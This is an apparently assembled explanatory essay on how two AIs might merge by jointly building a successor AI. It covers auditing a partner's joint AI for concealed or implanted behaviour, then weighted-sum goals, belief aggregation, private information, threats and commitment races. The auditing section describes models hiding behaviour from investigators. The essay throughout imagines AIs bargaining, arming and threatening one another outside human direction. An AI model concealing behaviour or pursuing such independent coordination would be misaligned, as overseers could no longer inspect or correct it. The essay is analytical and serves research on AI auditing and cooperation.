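How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the investigator's tools. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of investigations when models had learned from documents and received the milder training. When models had learned from demonstrations and received the more thorough training, the advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared.

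These differences could decide whether a merger goes ahead. In an earlier example, an AI that would gain 20 from an honest merger and lose 100 from a rigged one had to be about 83% sure that its partner was honest. Suppose half of all potential partners would rig the joint AI, and an audit never flags an honest design. If the audit catches 58% of rigged designs, a design that passes is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42), or about 70%, and the AI should refuse. If the audit catches 86.6%, that probability rises to about 88%, and the AI should accept. But a partner that meant to cheat would pick the kind of training that is hardest to audit.

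A stronger investigator with more time would probably do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a merger, however, the cheating AI might be as capable as the investigator. The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in some ways. Every model in it was hiding something and the agent knew this, so the results don't show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results on behaviours that researchers implanted may not apply to behaviours that arise on their own. Even better tools may never catch everything, because in theory a model can conceal behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

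### A new AI that has to be trained

Dai's claim that a new AI is much easier to check than an existing one applies to a program that somebody writes. If the parties train the joint AI, they can read the training data and procedure in advance, but the AI's goal forms only during training. By the time they can inspect the AI itself, it already has a history and may have goals that neither party chose.

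Building the network together still gives them advantages that an AI inspecting a finished rival lacks. They can keep copies from every stage of training and test them for as long as they like. Either party can reject the result and ask to start again. They can also agree on a training method that makes auditing easier, and forbid any training that teaches the network to hide things. If proofs of training become practical for large models, each party could also confirm that the other had added nothing to the data.

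They would lose much of this advantage if they started from the network that one party already runs and adjusted its goal, which they might be tempted to do because training a capable network from scratch is expensive. The other party would then have to look for concealed behaviour in an existing AI, which is the task Dai hoped to avoid.

Joint construction protects the parties from each other more than from accidents. The new network could end up with a goal that neither party foresaw, leaving one or both worse off than if they had stayed apart. If one AI understands training much better than the other, it could also exploit the other's inability to predict the result, by proposing data that looks fair but that it knows will produce a network that favours it.

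The parties could also use neural networks to design the joint AI but not to run it. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful networks directly. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code, which they would then verify, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark says his collaborators are doing this kind of verification for the messaging app Signal.

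Two AIs could write their joint AI in the same way, which would make Dai's claim much stronger. They would still have to watch for tricks, since these can be hidden in written code too. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write malicious code that looked innocent on inspection. A formal proof would catch such a trick if the trick violated a property that the parties had thought to specify.

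The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to write ordinary code that can do everything a large neural network can. The parties might compromise by writing a small program that contains the agreed weights for their goals and makes the final decisions using predictions from neural networks. They could check that program's arithmetic completely. But before it can add up the value of a forest and a telescope, something has to identify what counts as a forest, and that would probably be a neural network.

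## Whether a weighted sum of goals suits both parties

Even if the forest AI and the astronomy AI can check every line of the joint AI's code, they still have to choose its goal. Dai proposed a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions (these weights are unrelated to those in a neural network). The main argument for this is a theorem about group decisions that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both parties will like the result, and by September 2008 Dai had found two cases in which they would refuse to merge.

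### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that the members of a group and whoever decides for them all rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, using the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the decider is too. It follows that the decider's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Every weight is positive if the decider also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member prefers it and no member prefers the other.

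The mountain from the earlier example shows the idea of the proof. The forest AI values trees everywhere at 10, telescopes everywhere at 0 and a shared mountain at 7. The astronomy AI values them at 0, 10 and 6. Let a bare mountain be worth 0 to both AIs and to the joint AI, and let the joint AI value trees everywhere at *a* and telescopes everywhere at *b*. Now compare two lotteries:

- The shared mountain and a bare mountain each have a 50% chance.
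- Trees everywhere has a 35% chance, telescopes everywhere 30%, and a bare mountain 35%.

Both lotteries are worth 3.5 to the forest AI and 3 to the astronomy AI. Since neither AI minds which lottery it gets, the joint AI must not mind either. Half its value for the shared mountain must therefore equal 0.35*a* + 0.3*b*, so it values the shared mountain at 0.7*a* + 0.6*b*. That is a weighted sum of the two AIs' own values for the shared mountain, 7 and 6, with weights of *a*/10 and *b*/10. A similar pair of lotteries fixes the joint AI's value for any other plan, so *a* and *b* determine all its values.

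According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have proved his theorem in other ways. A joint AI that runs on a neural network would probably not respect unanimity perfectly. This may not matter much, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a decider that violates unanimity only slightly still has a utility function close to a weighted sum.

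Two AIs looking for an efficient deal could also arrive at a weighted sum of their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains why with geometry. Each policy the joint AI could follow is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the points fill a convex region, one without dents. At any efficient point on the edge of that region, you can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point maximises the sum of the two utilities with those weights.

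### The scale of a utility function

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't determine what they are. Choosing them is difficult because each AI's utility scale is arbitrary, which is also why "equal weights" was ambiguous in the mountain example. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states formally that an agent's utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant). The astronomy AI's choices therefore show that it prefers telescopes to trees, but not whether it wants telescopes more than the forest AI wants trees.

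The parties could adopt a rule for the scale, such as giving each AI's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But the result depends on which outcomes they include. Suppose they include a space telescope, which the astronomy AI values at 40. The rule then divides all the astronomy AI's numbers by 40 and the forest AI's by 10. With equal weights, planting trees everywhere now scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and sharing the mountain scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. The joint AI therefore plants trees everywhere, and the astronomy AI loses its share of the mountain because the scale included a telescope that nobody was going to build.

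So the parties have to bargain over the weights. In some cases, though, no weights would satisfy them both.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai imagined one AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another whose only goal is to turn it into staples. Each AI's utility is 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each.

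For example, suppose each AI has a 30% chance of success if they fight. A joint AI with all their resources would have an 81% chance of filling the universe with paperclips if it chose to, or an 80% chance of filling it with staples instead.

| What happens | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs fight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The joint AI makes paperclips | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
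| The joint AI makes staples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The joint AI makes half of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The joint AI tosses a coin to choose a goal | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.4025 |

Both AIs prefer the coin toss to a war. But a joint AI with equal weights makes paperclips, because that gives the highest weighted sum, 0.405. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. If the parties raise the staple AI's weight to 0.51, the joint AI makes staples, and the paperclip AI refuses.

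No other weights would make the joint AI prefer the coin toss, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes and so can never exceed both. At one exact pair of weights, the joint AI would be equally willing to pursue either goal outright or toss the coin. This is why Dai thought that the two AIs might agree only to a joint AI that is irrational by the standard theory. He suggested that theorists had developed that theory for individuals, whereas an AI might have to represent a group's interests.

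Dai thought that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. A later reader pointed out that the threshold should depend on how each AI would do in a war, and in this example both would gain from any chance above 30%. Dai's argument also assumes that both AIs know which goal is easier. If neither knew, each might think its own goal equally likely to be the easier one, and both might accept a simple sum. Either could then gain by secretly finding out first and withdrawing if its own goal was harder.

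Economists met this problem long ago. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts that Harsanyi's theorem provoked an enormous debate about its ethical meaning and about equity. Peter Diamond gave a well-known example in 1967: if two people have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum can't rank the toss above both alternatives.

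### Drawing the weights by lot

About ten years after Dai's message, a LessWrong contributor proposed a fix in which the parties bargain over a probability distribution on weights instead of a single pair, then draw one pair and build a joint AI that uses it. The paperclip and staple AIs could agree on a 50% chance of weights of 1 and 0 and a 50% chance of weights of 0 and 1. Whichever pair they drew, the joint AI would be rational by the standard theory, and before the draw each party would have about a 40% chance of success.

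The same contributor used an example to show why fixed weights aren't enough. Suppose two AIs want to split a dollar, and each values every cent equally.

| Split of the dollar | Weights 0.51 and 0.49 | Weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Weights 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first AI | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 50 cents each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All to the second AI | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

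Suppose a joint AI divides a dollar between two AIs by maximising a weighted sum of their shares. If the weights are unequal, it gives the whole dollar to the AI with the larger weight, however small the difference. If both weights are 0.5, every split scores 0.50, so it has no reason to choose the even one. It might leave one AI with 10 cents even if that AI could have got 30 without an agreement. But if the two AIs toss a coin to decide whose weight is 1 and whose is 0, each gets 50 cents on average, and they can produce any other average split by changing the odds.

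Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains that when the edge of the region of possible deals has a flat stretch, weights that match its slope give every deal on it the same weighted sum, so they don't select a particular one. He suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves. Many goals might already produce a curved edge, because extra resources are often worth less the more a party has. If two AIs were splitting a dollar and each valued its share at the square root of the amount, equal weights would give each 50 cents, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them about 69 and 31 cents. The parties could then reach any split they liked with fixed weights.

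Dai accepted that a lottery works technically but didn't find it satisfying. The parties choose a mixture of goals, then use the lottery to create an AI that pursues only one part of it. He argued that if the parties can get what they want only by choosing a rational AI at random, their joint preferences aren't rational by the standard theory. This may not matter much for a merger, since the parties care about their prospects and the lottery improves them. It matters more if the joint AI later faces a decision the parties didn't foresee. The resulting AI has no desire to be fair to the party that lost, and it won't hold another lottery unless its program requires it to.

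### Averaging beliefs

In Dai's other example, two AIs want the same thing but have different beliefs. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, and each AI can try one the next day. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ.

Alone, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge first, Dai supposed, the joint AI averages their beliefs and gives each guess a probability of about 0.45. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, which is less than 2, so it keeps the money. Both AIs can foresee this, and both refuse to merge. (The figure of 0.45 assumes that each AI thinks the other's guess is almost certainly wrong. Even if each gave its remaining 10% to the other's guess, the average would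 be 0.5, and 1.5 is still too little.)

The example also assumes that the joint AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, as each party did alone. Dai doesn't discuss this assumption, and other values are possible. Suppose the safe contains a discovery that would be worth 3 to each AI whoever opened it, while each dollar would otherwise buy something that only its owner wants. In an equal-weight sum, the contents are then worth 6 and the dollar is still worth 2. Trying a guess is worth 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the joint AI tries a guess. Dai's conclusion holds if the contents can serve only one party's goal at a time, because the ratio of 3 to 2 then stays the same after the merger.

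A different way of averaging wouldn't solve the general problem. Harsanyi's theorem relies on shared probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when the parties' probabilities differ. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that a group can't combine its members' beliefs separately from their goals and still respect every unanimous preference, unless it adopts one member's beliefs. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 within the standard theory of subjective probability.

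An example from Critch and Russell helps explain why. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

Because Alice thinks red is nine times as likely as green, she would give up almost 9 units of utility in the green case to gain 1 in the red case. If the trade doesn't affect Bob, a robot that respects unanimity must make it. A robot that cares about Alice at all must therefore give red a probability of 0.9. But the same reasoning about Bob requires a probability of 0.1. A robot with a single set of beliefs can't assign both probabilities, so it must ignore either Alice or Bob entirely.

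Economists have looked for weaker versions of the unanimity condition, because people can agree on a plan for contradictory reasons and it isn't obvious that a group should respect such an agreement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* discusses work by Kurata and Nakamura (2025), who weakened the condition and studied groups that hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. A weaker condition may suit a government that decides for its citizens, but two AIs that can each refuse to merge have less reason to accept one, because each will judge the merger by its own beliefs.

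### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell let the robot keep both sets of beliefs. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet, to splitting the cake.

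A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and splits it if her weight is in between. Critch and Russell show that every such robot is worse than the bet for at least one of the two, by that person's own estimate.

They also prove that when the parties' beliefs differ, a robot following an efficient policy must judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose the weights start out equal and the robot sees a red cake, which Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1.

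| After the robot sees a red cake | Fixed weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Shifted weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but it changes how much each party's goal counts as well as how much the robot relies on each party's predictions. If the parties have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of each observation, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed sum is therefore a special case.

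The two AIs at the safe could use the same idea. They would both prefer a joint AI that tries both combinations and uses the contents for the goal of whichever AI guessed right. Averaging their beliefs ruled out this bet, even though each AI would expect 2.7 from it, compared with 2 if the joint AI kept the money.

The weights can shift fast. If a second event turns out as Alice predicted, again with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, her weight rises to about 0.99. Smaller disagreements also add up. Suppose twenty separate events happen, and one party had given each a 60% probability while the other had given each 50%. Equal weights would then become roughly 0.97 and 0.03. Two AIs could agree to merge on equal terms and soon have a joint AI that works almost entirely for one of them. Both would have accepted this risk because each expected its own weight to grow, and at least one of them would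 have been mistaken.

Critch's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should learn from his opinion before betting against it, and Critch suggests that she might offer him some of her weight in return for the information. Two AIs that exchanged all their evidence before merging might have much less to bet on, although they could still interpret that evidence differently because they started from different assumptions.

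The result also gives the parties more to inspect. In Dai's original proposal, they had to check the agreed utility function. An efficient joint AI would need each party's model of the world, a rule for shifting the weights, and sensors that both parties trusted. The sensors matter because an AI that could make the robot see a red cake would gain control over the robot's goal.

### Procedures that survive a merger

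When a reader raised Critch's result in 2019, Dai replied that it might be possible to set the issue aside. He expected AIs that can merge to use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents with such a procedure would merge into another agent of the same kind. Theorists already look for procedures that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself, and Dai was extending that test to merging. The standard theory fails the extended test, as both of his 2008 examples show.

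Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, which he had proposed, might pass. An updateless agent uses its starting beliefs to choose a complete plan for every observation it might make. It then follows the plan without reconsidering it when it learns which observation has occurred.

A trick known on LessWrong as "probability as caring" shows why this might work. Alice could describe herself as giving red and green equal probabilities but caring nine times as much about cake in the red case, and she would still choose the same plans. If Bob does the same for green, they share probabilities and differ only in their goals, so Harsanyi's theorem applies. A joint agent with equal, fixed weights gives Alice the cake if it is red and Bob the cake if it is green. Critch and Russell produce the same policy by shifting the weights, so the two descriptions are equivalent as long as the agent sticks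 to its original plan.

Dai said that he hadn't thought about this much, and he made an exception for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Critch's result also leaves out logical uncertainty. The coin toss remains a problem for an updateless agent too. It can follow a plan that includes a toss, but if it ranks plans by a fixed weighted sum, it has no reason to prefer the toss to giving everything to one party.

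### Coalitions instead of sums

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had recently left OpenAI, went further in 2025. He argued that once two agents have merged into a maximiser of a weighted sum, nothing in the merged agent separately respects the interests of either. The two might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their existing goals can't include that value. This makes merging very risky when they can't foresee every situation, and in practice they never can.

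Ngo proposed that the parties bargain over a way of making decisions instead of a goal. They might divide decisions by type, vote, choose at random who decides, or use the cake-sharing rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses. He wanted procedures that each party does best by following honestly, which isn't true of a weighted sum if the parties can lie about their utilities. He imagined "coalitional agents" whose parts settle their beliefs through a prediction market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He saw some support for this in Critch's result, since parties that stake their influence on their predictions behave somewhat like traders in such a market. He called the work vague and tentative.

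One commenter objected that two AIs would want an efficient merger, which would produce an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their goals, with a coin toss where the edge of the region is flat. The commenter expected the edge to be curved for AIs with complicated goals, so they would rarely need the coin. Ngo replied that the parties often can't build any merged agent they like. They might have to give one party control and trust it to remember the other to get a perfectly consistent agent, and each might reasonably prefer to keep some power even if this wastes resources.

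Dai answered with secure joint construction, which lets the parties build a new agent without putting either of them in charge. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained explicit utility functions that the parties could combine, and not if it was a neural network that nobody could interpret. Dai and the commenter may both be right, about different AIs. If the parties can write down and check their goals, a weighted sum with lotteries and shifting weights can serve them at least as well as a procedure that wastes resources. If they can't, they have a good reason to keep some control.

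That control has a drawback, though, because the parts of a coalitional agent would go on voting and bidding for their own ends, much as Chrysler's and Daimler-Benz's managers did on their shared board. Rules that reward honesty might reduce the resulting losses, but somebody would have to design and maintain them for as long as the coalition lasted. The parties would avoid the dangers of a single fixed goal by bringing back the private interests that Dai's merger was supposed to remove.

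## Whether open source code removes bargaining

Whatever form the joint goal takes, two AIs still have to settle how much each gets. Dai conceded in 2009 that merging enforces agreements but doesn't help anyone reach them. In the same exchange, he asked his critic whether it might help AIs bargain if they knew each other's source code, and wondered whether that was the insight he was missing.

Two parties may fail to reach a deal because each hides what it would accept. Open source code could do a lot to fix that. But parties that know everything about each other may still disagree over how to split the gains, and open code doesn't settle that conflict and may make it worse.

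### Deals lost to private information

Suppose a machine is worth $30 to its seller. The buyer values it at either $100 or $40, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If she asks for $100, she sells half the time and gains $35 on average. If she asks for $40, she always sells but gains only $10. So she asks for $100, and they miss a worthwhile sale whenever he values it at $40.

A cleverer procedure can't in general avoid this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered procedures that both parties enter willingly and in which neither gains by misrepresenting its valuation. They showed that when both valuations are private, no such procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, restates the theorem for cases where the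 parties can't be sure that trading would benefit them, and lists mergers among the negotiations in which payments play a central role.

The subsidy is needed because the buyer and seller must each have a reason to report their valuations honestly. Under one such rule, the buyer pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the machine is worth $30 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $100, and someone else has to supply the other $70.

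When two AIs consider merging, the most valuable information for each to hide may be how much it could get alone. If they would have 100 units to divide after merging and each could get 20 alone, merging would gain them 60 in total. But each would like the other to think it could get more alone. If both claim they could get 55, they appear to have nothing to gain from merging.

In 1995 Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists among his explanations an inability to commit to a peaceful alternative and a temptation to misrepresent private information, such as military strength. Secure joint construction would address the first problem, as in Dai's example of the die roll, but not the second. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges,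 2013) studies players who can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments but can't prove private facts. Such players can reach only agreements under which nobody gains by pretending to have different private information. The losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified would therefore remain even if agreements were perfectly enforced.

Reading the other party's code could remove them. *When Less Information is Good for Efficiency* notes that the outcome is trivially efficient if a seller can observe what the buyer would pay. In the example above, she would see that the machine is worth $40 to him and ask for $40. Every worthwhile sale would go through, but the buyer would gain nothing, so he has good reason to keep his code closed until she has promised something about the price.

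Code also leaves some facts out. It might show what an AI wants and how it rates its chances in a fight, but not how many machines it has in a secret data centre. The AI's fallback if there is no deal depends on those machines as well as on what the code shows.

### Disclosure on conditions

Parties sometimes reveal their secrets without any special arrangement. If a strong party can prove its strength without giving anything up, it will, and everyone will assume that a party that stays silent is weaker. The strongest of the silent parties then do better by proving their strength too, and this repeats until every party's strength is known. Economists call this unraveling.

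DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from research on war in which unraveling fails. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and Country 2 can accept or fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong, so a war is worth 20 to a weak Country 2 and 60 to a strong one.

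Country 1 is 90% sure that Country 2 is weak. If Country 1 offers 20, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 80, while a strong Country 2 fights a war that is worth 20 to Country 1. On average, Country 1 gets 74. Offering 60 would always avoid war but leave Country 1 with only 40. So Country 1 offers 20, and the two countries fight whenever Country 2 is strong.

Country 2 could let inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places it can't defend against a surprise attack. Country 1 would then offer 60, which is no more than the war was worth to Country 2, and attack the weak point as well. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspection. An AI that hands over a complete copy of its code has the same problem, because it can't prove one fact without exposing all the others.

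DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party instead submit a device, such as a program, that reads the other party's device and reveals information based on what it reads. Country 2's device could admit inspectors only if Country 1's device committed Country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer 70 to a strong Country 2. Country 1 would then keep 30 when Country 2 is strong, instead of the 20 it expects from war. If it still offered 20 to a weak Country 2, its average payoff would rise from 74 to 75.

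Devices of this kind can provably sustain every efficient agreement that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. Forges's restriction is no longer needed because a player can't profit by pretending to be another type when it must either reveal its true type or face the punishment.

The theorem assumes that players can stay silent but can't fake a disclosure, that their commitments bind them, and that the devices can read one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's institutions and AI systems don't have these abilities to the degree required. They also describe a program that approximates the devices. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the two-player version closely resembles Oesterheld's simulation-based program, except that it carries out an agreed plan instead of cooperating and imposes the harshest available punishment instead of defecting.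 Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so with 1% probability at each step and the highest payoff in the game is 5, nobody can gain more than about 0.1 by deviating.

This program has to be readable, which could reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. One suggestion is to keep the code for an AI's strategy separate from its private information. Another is to put copies of both AIs in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the devices decided, and if a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. The box doesn't have to make judgments, but both AIs would also have to inspect it.

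Even if all this works, the two countries still have to agree on a border. When Country 2 is strong, any division that gives it between 60 and 80 is better for both countries than war, and conditional disclosure can support a division that gives it 61 as well as one that gives it 79.

### Too many stable agreements

The 2009 merger game, in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback in case the plans differ, has the same problem in a simpler form. In the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the fallback, mutual cooperation is stable, but so is a coin toss between mutual cooperation and a plan in which only player 1 defects. Player 1 then gets an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, and player 2 gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Player 2 can't gain by naming another plan, because player 1 would then defect and player 2 would get at most 1. Player 1 could raise the probability of defecting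 alone to as much as two thirds, which would give it about 4.33 and leave player 2 with its security level of 1. The mirror-image agreements, which favour player 2, are also stable.

Economists reached a more general result at about the same time. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved that in any two-player game with finitely many moves, conditional commitments can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its security level. The commitments are voluntary, since a player can always play the original game without one.

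In one of their examples, each player can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. No pair of moves gives both players more than 2, but an even lottery over who relinquishes gives each an average of 5. The players can run the lottery through the devices they choose, much as Benja's programs did. Lotteries with other odds can give one player any average from 2 to 8 and the other the rest of the 10.

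Kalai and colleagues call the potential of such commitments "essentially unlimited". This makes it difficult for two players to pick one agreement. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma they consider only the even plan and the lopsided coin toss.

| | Player 2 names the even plan | Player 2 names the lopsided plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names the even plan** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 names the lopsided plan** | 1, 1 | 4, 1.5 |

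Both players want to name the same plan, but they disagree about which one. The game has one equilibrium in which both choose at random. Player 1 names the lopsided plan 80% of the time, and player 2 names it 40% of the time. Their plans fail to match 56% of the time, and the average payoffs are 2.2 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2. Both players would do better if they agreed on either plan. Enforcement in this game is perfect and neither player has a secret, so more inspection wouldn't help.

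### Rules for dividing the gains

The AIs could avoid this by adopting a rule that picks one deal. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. It picks the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, with fallbacks of 1, the even plan scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the lopsided plan scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the rule picks the even plan.

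Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It never selects an outcome when another would make one party better off and no party worse off, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it ignores the units in which each party measures its utility, and it gives the same result if options it would not have selected are removed. The condition about units would be useful to merging AIs. An AI that multiplied all its utilities by ten would also multiply every product by ten, leaving their order unchanged, so it could not gain by inflating its numbers as it could with a weighted sum.

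Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the condition about removed options and in 1975 proposed a rival rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose AIs A and B have 100 processors to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree, but A has no use for more than 60. Nash's rule gives each of them 50, just as it would if A had no limit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, because A can hope for at most 60 and B for 100, and each then gets 62.5% of its maximum.

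Both rules are reasonable, but A will favour Nash's and B will favour the other. If they have to bargain over which rule to adopt, they still have a bargaining problem, with 12.5 processors at stake. AIs that already shared a rule, perhaps because the same developer built them, would avoid this argument. Reading each other's code would show them whether they share a rule, but it would not resolve a disagreement.

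### Threats

Each of these rules starts from the fallbacks, so a party can improve its share by changing them. Suppose two AIs have 100 to divide and each could get 20 alone. Nash's rule gives each its fallback of 20 plus half of the remaining 60, or 50. If A finds a way to cut B's fallback to 0, the gain from agreeing rises to 80, so A gets 20 + 40 = 60 and B gets 40. A never has to carry out the threat. A would also get 60 if it instead raised its own fallback to 40.

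A and B would therefore each pay up to 10 for a weapon that they never expect to use. If the weapon costs 6, the outcomes are as follows, with A's share first.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 50, 50 | 40, 54 |
| **A arms** | 54, 40 | 44, 44 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each AI does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with the same even split they could have had without arming, minus 6 each. A joint AI could enforce an agreement not to arm, but the AIs arm before it exists. Open code doesn't prevent this either, because inspection shows an AI as it is when it opens its code, after it has finished arming.

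If B's program ignored any threat that A made only to extract a better deal, A would have no reason to buy the weapon, but such a rule is hard to write. Suppose A buys up all the chips that B would need to survive alone. That might be extortion, or A might simply need chips. To tell which, B's program has to work out what A would have done if B had been impossible to influence, and A will have prepared an innocent answer. Even an ordinary refusal to sign looks like a threat to a party that badly needs the deal. One LessWrong contributor, who thought enforcement would be easy enough for AIs, called the line between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of finding a fair rule.

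### Commitment races

An AI can also change itself. Suppose A rewrites its program to refuse any share below 70, and then shows B the code. B can have 30 by agreeing or 20 by refusing, so it agrees. As *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling made this point about people in 1956, arguing that an irreversible commitment can act as a threat and benefit whoever makes it. A person who claims to be committed may be bluffing, but an AI with open code can prove its commitment.

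But B can do the same. If both commit to demanding 70, their demands total 140, no deal is possible, and each gets 20.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting danger in 2019 and called it a commitment race. Once B has seen that A is committed, its best response is to give way. So each AI has reason to commit before the other does, and before it learns anything that would make giving way the sensible choice. Careful thought takes time, and predicting a rival in detail may reveal that it has already committed, so both are under pressure to commit while they know little about each other. They may lock in crude demands that turn out to be incompatible, and each may regret it as soon as it reads the other's code.

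*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen between programs that read each other's code perfectly. In its example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both principals get 0.

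Each assistant could submit a program that gives way if the other program is completely inflexible and otherwise insists on its principal's favourite slot. If each side thinks the other will probably submit a program like that, its own best choice is an inflexible program. Both then submit inflexible programs, and the meeting never takes place, because although each program can read the other, neither can respond to what it reads.

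A protocol called *Boomerang* tries to slow such races down. After a compulsory waiting period, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment before it becomes binding. That decision can depend on what others have decided. Two AIs that had both demanded 70 would have a chance to notice the conflict and back down. But the protocol helps only if the parties adopt it before they start making commitments, and an AI that could secretly bind itself outside the protocol would still have the advantage.

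### Making disagreement less costly

Some researchers try to limit the damage from the conflict over shares rather than resolve it. Their standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Each driver most wants to dare while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether we should let Alice and Bob play Chicken or simply give each of them $5. The answer depends on how they would play, and nobody may know that. But sometimes one game is better than another for both players however they play. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called a change of this kind a safe Pareto improvement when they proposed the idea in 2021. (A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.)

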